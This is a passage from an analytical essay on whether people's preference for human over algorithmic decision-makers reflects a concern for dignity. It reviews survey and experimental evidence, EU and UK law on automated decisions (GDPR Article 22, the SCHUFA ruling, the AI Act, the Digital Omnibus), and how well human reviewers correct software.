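The people most likely to hold a strong objection are the 13% who had an accurate algorithm and switched to an inaccurate human. Some of them may just have been careless, because 17% of the people with an accurate human switched to an inaccurate algorithm, and presumably few did so on principle. But a lower price or a quicker answer will have tempted some of that 17%, while nothing in the survey rewarded switching to the inaccurate human.

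"Fairly accurate" is also vague, so readers could believe that a fairly accurate human beats a fairly accurate machine. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) instead showed participants profiles of loan applicants with predictions, from either a statistical model or a human analyst, about whether they would repay. The predictions were identical, mistakes included. People still rated the model as less fair and harder to understand. They also rated an unbiased model about the same as a human who was biased against women.

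Participants who had seen the model's record also rated it as less accurate than others rated an analyst with the same record. So their resistance may still have come partly from expecting more errors, even though the model made no more of them. Researchers can't remove that expectation just by telling people that a machine is accurate, or even by showing them. Some of the 60% who chose the fairly accurate human probably still expected fewer mistakes from a human.

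Bambauer and Risch say that they can't tell from their data why people preferred humans. Their stories also share a problem with the European surveys, in which most people said they would rather have a human judge them. In the stories, the human decided "based on his/her experience" and the algorithm used "a set of variables built into the program", so people were again comparing an officer with discretion, (a), to software with a points table, (c).

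### Verdicts and other decisions

Readers were most likely to want a human for the traffic fine (56%), followed by the drug trial (50%), the gift card (44%) and the loan (42%). Bambauer and Risch conclude that people want a human more as the stakes rise. These results don't fit that conclusion very well, because the fine was about $250, while the loan was for $20,000 and the disease in the drug trial could be life-threatening.

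The fine is the only decision that finds the reader guilty of something. A pilot version of the survey also included a criminal charge, and the preference for a human was no stronger there than for the traffic fine. If the preference depended on the stakes, it should have been stronger for the criminal charge. Both results are roughly what we'd expect if people object to a machine passing a verdict on them, or if they hope for leniency. The driver in the story rolled slowly past a stop sign, as "most drivers do", and a traffic judge who also drives might well excuse that.

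Qin and colleagues (2025) compared many more kinds of decision in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, which combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They measured preferences in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. People preferred AI (0.27) when it seemed more capable than humans and the matter didn't call for personal treatment. If either condition failed, they preferred humans (−0.50).

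A supplementary analysis is more informative about dignity. Qin and colleagues divided the decisions at the median on both questions, how capable AI seemed and how much the matter called for personal treatment. Positive numbers mean that people preferred AI:

| | Less personal | More personal |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.70 | −0.40 |

The top row fits the dignity explanation, because people wanted a human for personal matters even where AI seemed relatively capable. But the number at the bottom right isn't the worst of the four, as it should be if machines offended people's dignity in personal matters and also made more mistakes. In another version of the analysis, which grouped the decisions differently and left out eight outliers, the bottom-row numbers were closer together (−0.47 and −0.36), but personal matters still didn't come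 out worse. Perhaps a second good reason for wanting a human adds little to the first.

"Personal" also covers much more than judgements of character or merit, including medical diagnoses. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, told MIT that people want a recruiter or doctor "who can see them as distinct from other people". Someone could want this out of self-respect, or because of uniqueness neglect, which may be only a fear of getting the wrong treatment.

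The meta-analysis also overlaps with the evidence in earlier sections, since it includes Longoni's experiments on medical care, Newman's on staffing, and Bigman and Gray's on moral decisions. Its newest papers date from 2022, so hardly any participants can have been thinking of a language model.

*Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, by Dong, Conway and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence that people single out AI judges. They asked 500 people in each of 20 countries, including France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries, while AI journalists were the least or second least feared in 17.

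Dong and colleagues thought that people fear AI in a job when they doubt it could have the character the job requires. They therefore also asked participants how far each job needs eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and competence, and how far AI could ever have them. The number of traits on which participants thought AI could meet the job's needs accounted for 40% of the variation in average fear across countries and occupations, but 0.4% of the variation among individuals. Each extra trait that AI could match lowered a person's fear by only about one point out of 100.

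The model also consistently underestimated the fear of AI judges. Since fairness and competence were among the eight traits, people seem to object to AI judges for some reason besides doubts about their qualities. That reason could be dignity. It could also be the high stakes, since judges send people to prison, though a doctor's mistake can kill. Participants were also asked about fear, which is a poor measure of moral objection, because a churchgoer might find a robot priest degrading without being afraid of it.

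### Habit, unfamiliarity and distrust

Bambauer and Risch randomly assigned people to start with an algorithm or a human, and their results show how much people stick with what they have. When price and speed were equal, 48% of those who started with an algorithm ended up choosing one, compared with 28% of those who started with a human. But 52% left the algorithm for a human, while only 28% left the human for an algorithm. If the tendency to stick with the starting option were the only influence, people would have left both at the same rate. Attachment to the present arrangement could still explain some of this imbalance, because people have had human officials all their lives and the survey's algorithm only briefly.

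MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) reports from the meta-analysis that people were more averse to AI in countries with more education and internet use. We'd expect the opposite if unfamiliarity were the main cause of resistance. Dong and colleagues found no significant link between people's fears in a country and that country's investment in AI. But countries differ in many ways, and national averages can't show whether the individuals who use AI most are the ones who object to it.

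A second meta-analysis, *Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), gives more support to the idea that resistance will fade. It combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a fairly small average aversion of −0.21, with individual results ranging from −2.43 to 1.66. More realistic studies found smaller effects. Zehnle and colleagues conclude that the resistance depends strongly on context, is "rapidly evolving", and is often an artifact of how researchers study it. If so, studies that use short stories about imaginary algorithms may have exaggerated every explanation in the table, including dignity.

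Distrust of whoever runs the system is the explanation that researchers have tested least. In most experiments the same bank or court employs both the human and the machine, so distrust of the bank can't by itself explain a preference for the human. People would also have to think that software carries out the bank's wishes more faithfully than its staff do, which is plausible. Dong and colleagues compared countries' fears with a measure of the rule of law. If people feared AI judges because they feared the governments behind them, the fear should be greater where the rule of law is weak, but there was no significant correlation for any of the six jobs. With only 20 countries, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Religiosity didn't predict fear either, so the study doesn't support the idea that the fear comes from a belief in God-given dignity.

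The meta-analysis also suggests a cause that isn't in the table, which is fear of losing one's job to AI. People were less favourable to AI in countries with high unemployment, and Lu attributes this to that fear. A worker who has it might oppose software that selects job applicants even if they didn't object to being judged by a machine.

### Charm and prejudice

Hope for leniency is another explanation, and there is good evidence for it. *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) asked about 120 people to imagine applying to two companies, one where a personnel manager made the hiring decision and one where an AI did. Participants thought the AI would be more impartial, yet 77% preferred the manager. One participant explained that the machine "doesn't take into account my charm". Participants also thought the manager would give them a better chance of getting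 the job.

This gives another way to read the Bertelsmann surveys. People who agreed that algorithms may be objective but still wanted a human to judge them could have been defending their dignity, or they could have wanted someone slightly biased in their favour.

In a second study, 369 people chose between an AI and a human to make decisions about jobs, layoffs, university places and loans. The AI considered only merit, while the human also had preferences about things like race, gender, age or social class. When the human's preferences favoured the participant, 63% chose the human, compared with 19% when the preferences counted against the participant. When participants didn't know which way the preferences would go, 37% chose the human.

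The dignity explanation predicts that people's choices won't depend on the result they expect, but in this study they depended on it heavily. Self-interest doesn't explain everything, since 37% turned down a human who was biased in their favour. But the study is a weaker test of the dignity explanation than it seems, because being judged by a prejudiced human also offends dignity. A woman who would rather face software than a recruiter who looks down on women still cares about respect, and reasonably thinks that contempt from a human is worse than being processed by a machine. The study does count against the view that any human judge is better than a machine.

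The reversal also depended on how obvious the prejudice was. In a third study, 318 people imagined being a retail manager whom others in the industry either respected or looked down on, and chose whether a human or an AI would interview them for a new post and make the hiring decision. The AI was chosen by 19% of those who imagined being respected and 41% of those who imagined being looked down on, so most of the second group still wanted the human. They may have hoped to win the interviewer over, since nobody had told them that this interviewer looked down on them. The preference for humans reversed only in the second study, although Claudy and colleagues describe it as reversing when people notice human bias.

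### Applicants who chose an AI interviewer

Almost all of these choices were hypothetical. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied real ones with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Applicants submitted 70,884 applications, and those who passed an initial screening were randomly assigned an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, Anna, or a choice between the two. Anna said at the start of the interview that it was an AI.

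Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI. Even among those who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65% did. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally fair and were about equally likely to feel that the interviewer valued their time, but they found the AI less natural. These results are much more favorable to AI than those for the American AI interviews in the research on felt respect.

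However, human recruiters judged the answers and made every hiring decision, and the applicants knew this. Someone who believes that only a human may judge a human could therefore consistently have chosen to be interviewed by Anna, the AI interviewer. The experiment is strong evidence against a different claim, that having to explain yourself to a machine is degrading.

Applicants may also have chosen the AI for practical reasons. It could interview them at any time, including right after the invitation arrived, whereas they had to wait for a recruiter. Among applicants who dealt with the firm remotely, 82% chose the AI, compared with 69% of those who walked in, for whom the time saved presumably mattered less.

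Applicants' expectations of how well they would do seem to have influenced their choice here too. Those who chose the AI had slightly lower scores on the language test (3.14 out of 6, against 3.37) and on the analytical test. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes later work on the same experiment by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, who treat the choice as strategic, with applicants picking the interviewer with whom they expect to look stronger. Some of these applicants may have doubted that they could charm a human, as Claudy's participants thought they could. The choice isn't much evidence about dignity in either case.

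About 5% of the applicants whom the firm assigned to the AI did end the interview because they were unwilling to talk to an AI. Some may have felt insulted, but nobody knows how many. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, points out that the experiment covered one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. Most Europeans surveyed by Eurobarometer said they dislike the use of such technology to select applicants, but the experiment can't show what they would do.

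### Preferring a machine because it doesn't judge

Some people prefer a machine because they believe it can't judge them, and others refuse one for the same reason. A man with a sexually transmitted infection, for example, may prefer to type his history into a computer because he thinks it won't think less of him, as a nurse might. If he's right, he can disclose embarrassing details without losing anyone's respect. His concern for status dignity counts in favour of the machine, as it did for the care home resident who disliked having a stranger see her naked.

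Bambauer and Risch tested whether people's choice between a person and an algorithm depends on how private the information is. They told some readers that the decider would see private information, such as whether they paid their bills on time or had ever lost a job, and told others that it would see only what anyone could find online. They expected this to affect the choice, in one direction or the other, but 53% chose the algorithm when it could see private information and 51% when it couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. One reader did write that they had picked the algorithm in the coffee shop story because they didn't want a person to know all the details of their purchases.

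Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* suggests that opposite preferences may have cancelled out. Some people may prefer algorithms "because code doesn't judge", while others would rather reveal sensitive matters to someone who can understand them. The paper cites research on medical interviews in which patients differed in the same way. This explanation is plausible, but the paper's data can't show whether people had strong, opposite preferences or simply didn't care.

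The AI interviews in the Philippines provide a little more evidence. In a survey afterwards, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a human. Both percentages represent few people, but the difference was statistically significant. An AI interview may be more dignified for a woman who has had to put up with remarks from recruiters.

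So a concern for dignity can lead people to prefer either a human or a machine, and an average preference for humans is a poor measure of how many people have that concern. The two groups may not disagree. The man with the infection wants a machine to take his history, but he might still insist on a human judge to decide whether he is a fit father.

### What a price in accuracy would show

The method of the Danish study of medical AI can also estimate how much accuracy people would give up to have a human decide. In a simple choice model, each option has a value, and people tend to choose the option with the higher value. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each percentage point of accuracy adds 0.1 to an option's value and a human decider adds 0.6. People would then value a human decider as much as six extra percentage points of accuracy.

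- A human who is right 84% of the time is worth 84 × 0.1 + 0.6 = 9.0.
- A machine that is right 90% of the time is worth 90 × 0.1 = 9.0.

If having a human decide is worth 0.6 and each point of accuracy is worth 0.1, people would give up 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6 points of accuracy to have a human. In a logit model, the most common kind of choice model, a value of 0.6 also means that about 65% would choose the human if the human and the machine were equally accurate. This happens to be the share who chose the human in Bambauer and Risch's survey when accuracy was unknown.

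Six points is a lot, since it means six more wrong decisions in every hundred, but the 0.6 is the value of everything that people associate with a human decider, not only dignity. People may not quite believe that the machine is right 90% of the time. If they privately assume 87%, three of the six points are ordinary doubts about accuracy. If the hope that a human will make an exception is worth another two, only one point is left for dignity, habit and everything else. Some defenders of the dignity objection would take the six points as proof that people care about more than getting the right answer, but even twenty points wouldn't prove it, because they could consist of the same things in larger amounts.

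The figure also depends on how much attention people give to accuracy. If each point of accuracy added only 0.05 to an option's value, the same 0.6 would equal twelve points instead of six, even though people's preference for human judges had not changed.

To separate the causes, the experiment needs to include the officer in (b), who must follow the same points table as the software and so can't be lenient or consider anything the table leaves out. Suppose an officer with discretion adds 0.6 to an option's value, an officer bound by the table adds 0.1, and each point of accuracy adds 0.1. People would then give up five points of accuracy for discretion but only one to have a human decide. If the officer bound by the table adds 0.5 instead, people mainly want a human to decide, whether or not that person has discretion.

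Even then, the reason might be that people are used to officers and not to software. To test this, the researchers should offer the same choice for a decision that doesn't involve judging anyone, such as which locker each new employee gets. If the officer with the table is worth 0.5 there too, dignity isn't the explanation. If that officer is worth 0.5 when rejecting an applicant but nothing when assigning lockers, a dignity objection becomes the most likely explanation, though distrust of the agency could still contribute when more is at stake.

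The experiments by Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz came close to the first of these comparisons, but only for sharing out money.

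## Whether a human in the decision answers the objection

Since the 1970s, European lawmakers have responded to worries about automated judgement mainly by requiring a human somewhere in the decision. If this works, a rejected job applicant should have little to object to once an officer has looked at the software's decision. But officers can look at a file in very different ways, and merely looking at it does not answer some versions of the objection.

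### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

France's data protection law of 6 January 1978 treated courts more strictly than everyone else. If a decision assessed someone's behaviour, a court could not base it on an automated profile of that person, such as a risk score. Public authorities and companies, including banks, could use such a profile, but not as their only basis. Someone who thinks that only a human may judge what people deserve would probably draw a similar line. The law also declared that computing must not harm "human identity", and it let people challenge the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

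Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the idea to the other member states. It gave everyone a right not to be subject to an important decision based solely on automated processing that evaluates traits such as their creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. When the European Commission proposed the directive in 1990, it argued that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they lose their influence if powerful institutions look only at their "data shadow". In its revised proposal of 1992, it added that a computer's answer looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Oddly, Article 15 did not cover officials who defer to a machine in this way, because it applied only to decisions made without a human.

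These reasons resemble the demands for a hearing and for somebody who answers for the verdict, but Article 15 doesn't mention dignity. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, did invoke it when updating its data protection convention in 2018. According to the convention's explanatory report, human dignity requires safeguards against treating people as "mere objects", which is close to the German object formula. So dignity is one of the reasons behind the European rules, but lawmakers often preferred more concrete ones, as critics of the word "dignity" would advise.

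### What Article 22 forbids

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, and its Article 22 replaced Article 15. It also speaks of a "right not to be subject" to certain decisions, but the EU's Court of Justice reads it as a prohibition, which binds organisations even if nobody complains. Whether it forbids the applicant's rejection depends on three questions:

1. Did the decision have legal effects for her, or affect her in a similarly significant way? The regulation's preamble mentions online recruitment without human intervention as an example, so it did.
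2. Did the decision rest solely on automated processing? In (c), where software applies the points table and rejects her, it did.
3. Does an exception apply? The agency may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with her, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if she has given her explicit consent.

If the agency relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let her have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law determines which suitable safeguards apply. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about her health.

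Article 22's exception for consent is hard to reconcile with the view that people can't waive their dignity. In 1995, France's highest administrative court upheld a town's ban on dwarf-throwing because it violated human dignity, even though the man being thrown had agreed to it and wanted to keep his job. If a decision by software were an indignity of that kind, the applicant's consent couldn't make it acceptable. Article 22 lets her consent to it, which fits a rule that protects her autonomy.

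Data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a "token gesture" doesn't count as human involvement. The human must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The officer in (b) may not depart from the points table. Article 22 presumably applies if he reads her total off a screen but, strangely, not if he adds up the same points by hand, because then nothing is automated. The law thus treats (b) and (c) differently, as the objector wants. But this may only be because lawmakers were writing rules about data processing and had no reason to deal with rigid officials in the same law.

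### The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings

On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by buying a score from another company and having an employee formally issue the decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, which said that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would not have to explain the score even though it could, and the lender would usually be unable to explain it.

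An assessment can therefore count legally as a decision when little happens between it and the outcome. This is sensible, but the phrase "draws strongly" is vague. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led the lender to refuse the loan. If lenders overruled the score in a fifth of cases, it would be less clear whether the score counted as a decision.

In February 2025 the court ruled on what people can learn about such a decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances too weak. The court held that the agency must clearly explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Sending a complicated formula isn't enough, but it may be enough to say how far different data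 would have changed the result. If the agency claims the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to an authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Participants in experiments by Binns and colleagues found a refusal more just when it came with this kind of explanation than when it came with a story about a similar customer who had caused trouble. Such an explanation addresses the opacity of the decision and gives the customer something to dispute, but the customer still needs the right to human intervention to take the dispute to a person.

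### Oversight of a system and attention to a person

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers decisions in which a machine only assists. It sets detailed conditions for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit, public benefits and the courts. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that humans can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 lets people harmed by such a decision ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

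The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology laws. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists education and employment among the areas given a new timetable. According to The National Law Review, the amendment came into force in July 2026 and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate.

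Even when these duties apply, they don't guarantee that a human will look at the applicant's case. The AI Act requires humans to oversee the system, and a conscientious overseer could do this by studying error rates without ever opening an individual file. This would probably protect applicants from mistakes better than an officer who glances at each rejection, but it wouldn't satisfy an applicant who wants a human to consider her individually.

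### Where the reforms stand

On the same day in November 2025, the Commission proposed a second package, the Digital Omnibus, that would rewrite parts of the GDPR. Article 22 would set out when organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the change moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

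The Council, which represents the member states' governments, seems to have agreed. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that the Council's first draft dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note explaining the next draft, confirmed that the draft "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions".

But a further draft, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in May, kept one of the Commission's changes in its preamble. A bank that wanted to use the contract exception would not have to show that only a machine could make the decision. It could automate the refusal of a loan even if a loan officer was available to decide. The draft adds that the bank should choose the less intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions, but the bank would not have to compare these with a human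 decision. Borrowers and job applicants may lose more from this than the words "preserves the structure" suggest, since theirs are the cases that involve a contract.

None of this is law yet, so Article 22 still has its original wording. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks between the institutions can begin once Parliament has settled its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). That may take a while. In December, *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament's negotiations had paused because of a split within the EPP, Parliament's largest group.

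Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with looser rules, in force since February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by machine alone if they inform people, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data. A British applicant now usually gets a human only by asking for one after the decision, whereas EU rules still require a human to take part unless an exception applies.

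### What people think of mixed decisions

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, tested whether a human's involvement makes decisions seem fairer. Both work at a Max Planck Institute in Germany, but their 1,598 participants were Americans whom they recruited online. Each participant read about police choosing an area in which to search everybody for weapons, a school choosing its pupils, and an immigration officer deciding where refugees should live. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four procedures and asked how fair it was, from 1 to 7:

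| Who decides | Police searches | School places | Refugees | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Human who always does their own analysis as well as using the machine's | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Human who usually relies on the machine alone | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Machine alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

People liked the thorough combination best, apparently in large part because they expected it to be more accurate. Expected accuracy doesn't explain why they liked the machine least, since they expected it to be about as accurate as the human. When the researchers held expected accuracy constant, the machine's disadvantage against the human shrank only from 0.25 points to 0.21. People also gave similar answers about whether they would want a procedure for themselves and for the public, unlike the patients who resisted medical AI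 only for themselves.

The dignity explanation predicts both findings. But in the story about the machine, the officer also "cannot override the decision", while the human who decided alone had discretion. Participants may have disliked that there was no way to correct a mistake or make an exception. The disadvantage is also small, and every procedure scored above the midpoint of the scale. The preference for a human seems to depend on who the human is. It disappeared in the police scenario, which Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest may reflect distrust of American police officers.

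In the procedure in the third row of the table, a human may always overrule the machine but usually doesn't analyse the case. Under the European guidelines, most of these decisions would probably count as solely automated. Yet participants found the procedure about as fair as a human deciding alone, and somewhat fairer than the machine. They seem to give some weight to the official's power to step in, even if the official rarely uses it.

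The best European evidence comes from the German Internet Panel, which draws its members at random from the population. In a July 2021 experiment reported in Gerdon's *Challenges of Data-Driven Technologies for Social Inequality and Privacy* (2024), 3,930 panel members rated the fairness of decisions about bank products, jobs, early release from prison and help for the unemployed. A program either decided alone, gave an employee a recommendation, or only supplied information to an employee who decided. Panel members rated decisions made with a recommendation about as fair as those in which the program only supplied information, and rated both as fairer than decisions made by the program alone.

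Letting the program decide alone reduced approval most in the cases about jobs and prison. These are arguably the closest of the four to judging someone's merit or character, which fits the dignity explanation, but they may also be the cases with the most at stake. The University of Mannheim's *Beurteilung des Einsatzes von automatisierten Entscheidungen in verschiedenen Lebensbereichen*, a short summary of the experiment, concludes that people object to algorithms without human control, not to algorithms as such.

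That conclusion seems right, but every version of the story involved a computer program, so nobody rated a decision made by a human alone. Respondents also chose the two less favourable answers more often than the two more favourable ones. The stories left out how often the employee departed from the recommendation. Many respondents probably pictured someone who reads the file, and gave the employee credit for that.

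These experiments and the follow-up study of John Smith's bail hearing, in which even a cursory review closed the fairness gap, suggest that fairly little human involvement satisfies people. This is convenient for agencies, but it should worry everyone else, because an applicant can't tell from a rejection letter whether the officer who signed it spent an hour on her file or three seconds. An agency can therefore gain her acceptance without giving her case any real consideration. The ratings measure what people will accept, which may be less than they should get.

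### What a reviewer can supply

Suppose the agency offers the applicant one of two reviewers. Ms Weber phones her, hears that she spent the three years nursing her father and learning accounting, and can give her an interview. Mr Lang confirms four hundred rejections in a four-hour afternoon, an average of 36 seconds for each.

Weber can answer most of the objections. She can take account of the applicant's own choices, which the points table ignored. She listens, gives reasons, and can mean what she says. If she upholds the rejection because she thinks it is right, a person has endorsed it and can defend it to the applicant. Lang does none of this. His signature may make things worse, because the agency can now say that a human made the decision, and the applicant may not think to ask for another one.

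Weber needs both to hear the applicant and to be able to change the result. Without that power, she could listen sympathetically but the decision would stay the same. Even with it, she could correct a sum but wouldn't learn about the father unless she spoke to the applicant or read the applicant's letter.

It also matters when applicants are heard, because the right to human intervention applies to a decision that software has already made, so the person they speak to starts from a rejection. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students give their opinion before the experimenter set them a goal, others only afterwards, and others not at all. Students found the procedure fairest when they could speak beforehand, but they still found it fairer to speak afterwards than not at all. A late hearing is therefore worth having, though the agency shouldn't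 treat it as equivalent to an early one.

Weber's review doesn't satisfy someone who thinks no machine may judge a human. Suppose the software rejects 1,000 people and 20 ask for a review. Weber considers those 20, but software alone has judged the other 980. Defenders can reply that all 1,000 could have asked, just as convicted people benefit from the right to appeal even though most never use it. But an appeal normally follows a first judgement by a human, so the comparison holds only if the machine's verdict is good enough to stand when nobody complains. The strict objector denies that it is, and would want Weber to decide all 1,000 cases.

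The people who would benefit most from a review may be the least likely to ask for one. Someone who has had many rejections, reads the language poorly or fears annoying the agency will often not ask. An agency that takes dignity seriously should perhaps phone people instead of waiting for them to write.

### How well people correct machines

Even a reviewer who tries hard may not improve the results. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on humans to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require of them, and that the policies give governments an excuse to use faulty systems. Having an overseer also makes it easier for the agency and the software company to shift blame when something goes wrong.

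From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the category, and *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz, reports that they did so in 0.58% of cases. Clerks had little time, and some worried about having to justify a change to their superiors, so the more likely explanation is that many accepted the program's category without judging the case themselves. The low figure alone doesn't prove this, since the program might have been right 99% of the time.

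Researchers for the European Commission tested human oversight with 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy (*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). The professionals made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI and followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. This is a serious problem for the AI Act, which relies on human overseers to notice when something is wrong.

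Gerdon reviews older evidence, much of it from American courts, and it is mixed. Defendants whose risk score fell just above the cut-off for a higher category spent one to four weeks longer in detention before trial than defendants just below it. The two groups were nearly identical, so the label itself must have influenced the judges. Yet judges seem to have relied less on risk scores over time. In experiments, people departed from risk assessments to the defendant's disadvantage more often for black defendants than for white ones, so human discretion can also bring back the prejudice that a machine was supposed to remove.

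Reviewers sometimes catch mistakes. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied an American child welfare hotline where a technical fault had made some risk scores wrong (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, but they had other information about the families. Deference also isn't limited to machines. In three Dutch experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert.

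A simple calculation shows why review may help so little. Suppose that 100 of the software's 1,000 rejections are wrong. A reviewer looks at all of them, reverses half of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverses 5% of the 900 right ones. That leaves 50 wrong rejections and creates 45 wrong acceptances, so the number of mistakes falls only from 100 to 95. If the reviewer mistakenly reverses 10% of the right ones, it rises to 140. (Wrong acceptances may be less serious than wrong rejections, in which case the reviewer does more good than the totals suggest.)

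Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found something similar when they combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, especially at making decisions. Combining them tended to help when the human was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. So as AI improves, human review will probably become harder to defend as a way of avoiding mistakes. A defender of the dignity objection can accept this, because Weber's phone call would be worth something to the applicant even if it didn't make decisions more accurate on average. But then the agency should offer the call for that reason, and not promise fewer errors.

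### A right to a well-tested machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq thinks the law is wrong to give people a general right to a human decision. He considers four possible reasons for such a right: that humans are more accurate across the whole population, that people have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that the state should reason about people individually, and that automated decisions harm others. He argues that none of them justifies it, and he would usually prefer a court-enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

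A score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted outcome happens. When the bank gives 1,000 borrowers a score of 0.7, about 700 of them should repay. Calibration alone is a low standard, because if 70% of all borrowers repay, the bank could give everyone 0.7 and be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing safer borrowers from riskier ones. Huq wants his right to cover discrimination, privacy and due process as well as calibration.

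The strongest point in his favour is that a human decision may be a bad one. An asylum seeker assigned to the judge who admits 5% of applicants gets a human decision, but would be better off with a carefully tested machine. Testing also protects the 980 people Weber doesn't help because they never call her to ask for a review.

Huq's right would be hard for one person to use, though. To show that the software is badly calibrated, an applicant would need the results of thousands of other people and probably a statistician, whereas she could use a right to a human by making a phone call. In practice a regulator would have to enforce Huq's right for her, and she might never know it had. The right also offers her nothing if the software is excellent and she still wants to speak to someone who will answer for the decision, which is the case the dignity objection is about. Huq can reply that many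 human decision-makers don't offer this either, but that may be a reason to demand more of them.

The international lawyer Yuval Shany takes the other side in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision Under International Human Rights Law* (2023), arguing that such a right should be recognised internationally. Defenders of the right must say which decisions it covers. If it covers every parking fine, agencies will hire many people like Mr Lang. If it covers only decisions such as prison sentences, deportation or taking away someone's children, a state could afford to have people like Ms Weber make them before anything happens to the person.

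The two rights are also compatible, since an agency could test its software on everyone's results and give a hearing to anyone who wants one, though the hearings would require more staff. Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show evidence that the algorithm is suitable and that any human oversight works, and that the public should be able to review this justification. Useful evidence for applicants would include how often reviewers change a rejection, how long they spend on each file, and whether they talk to the people concerned.
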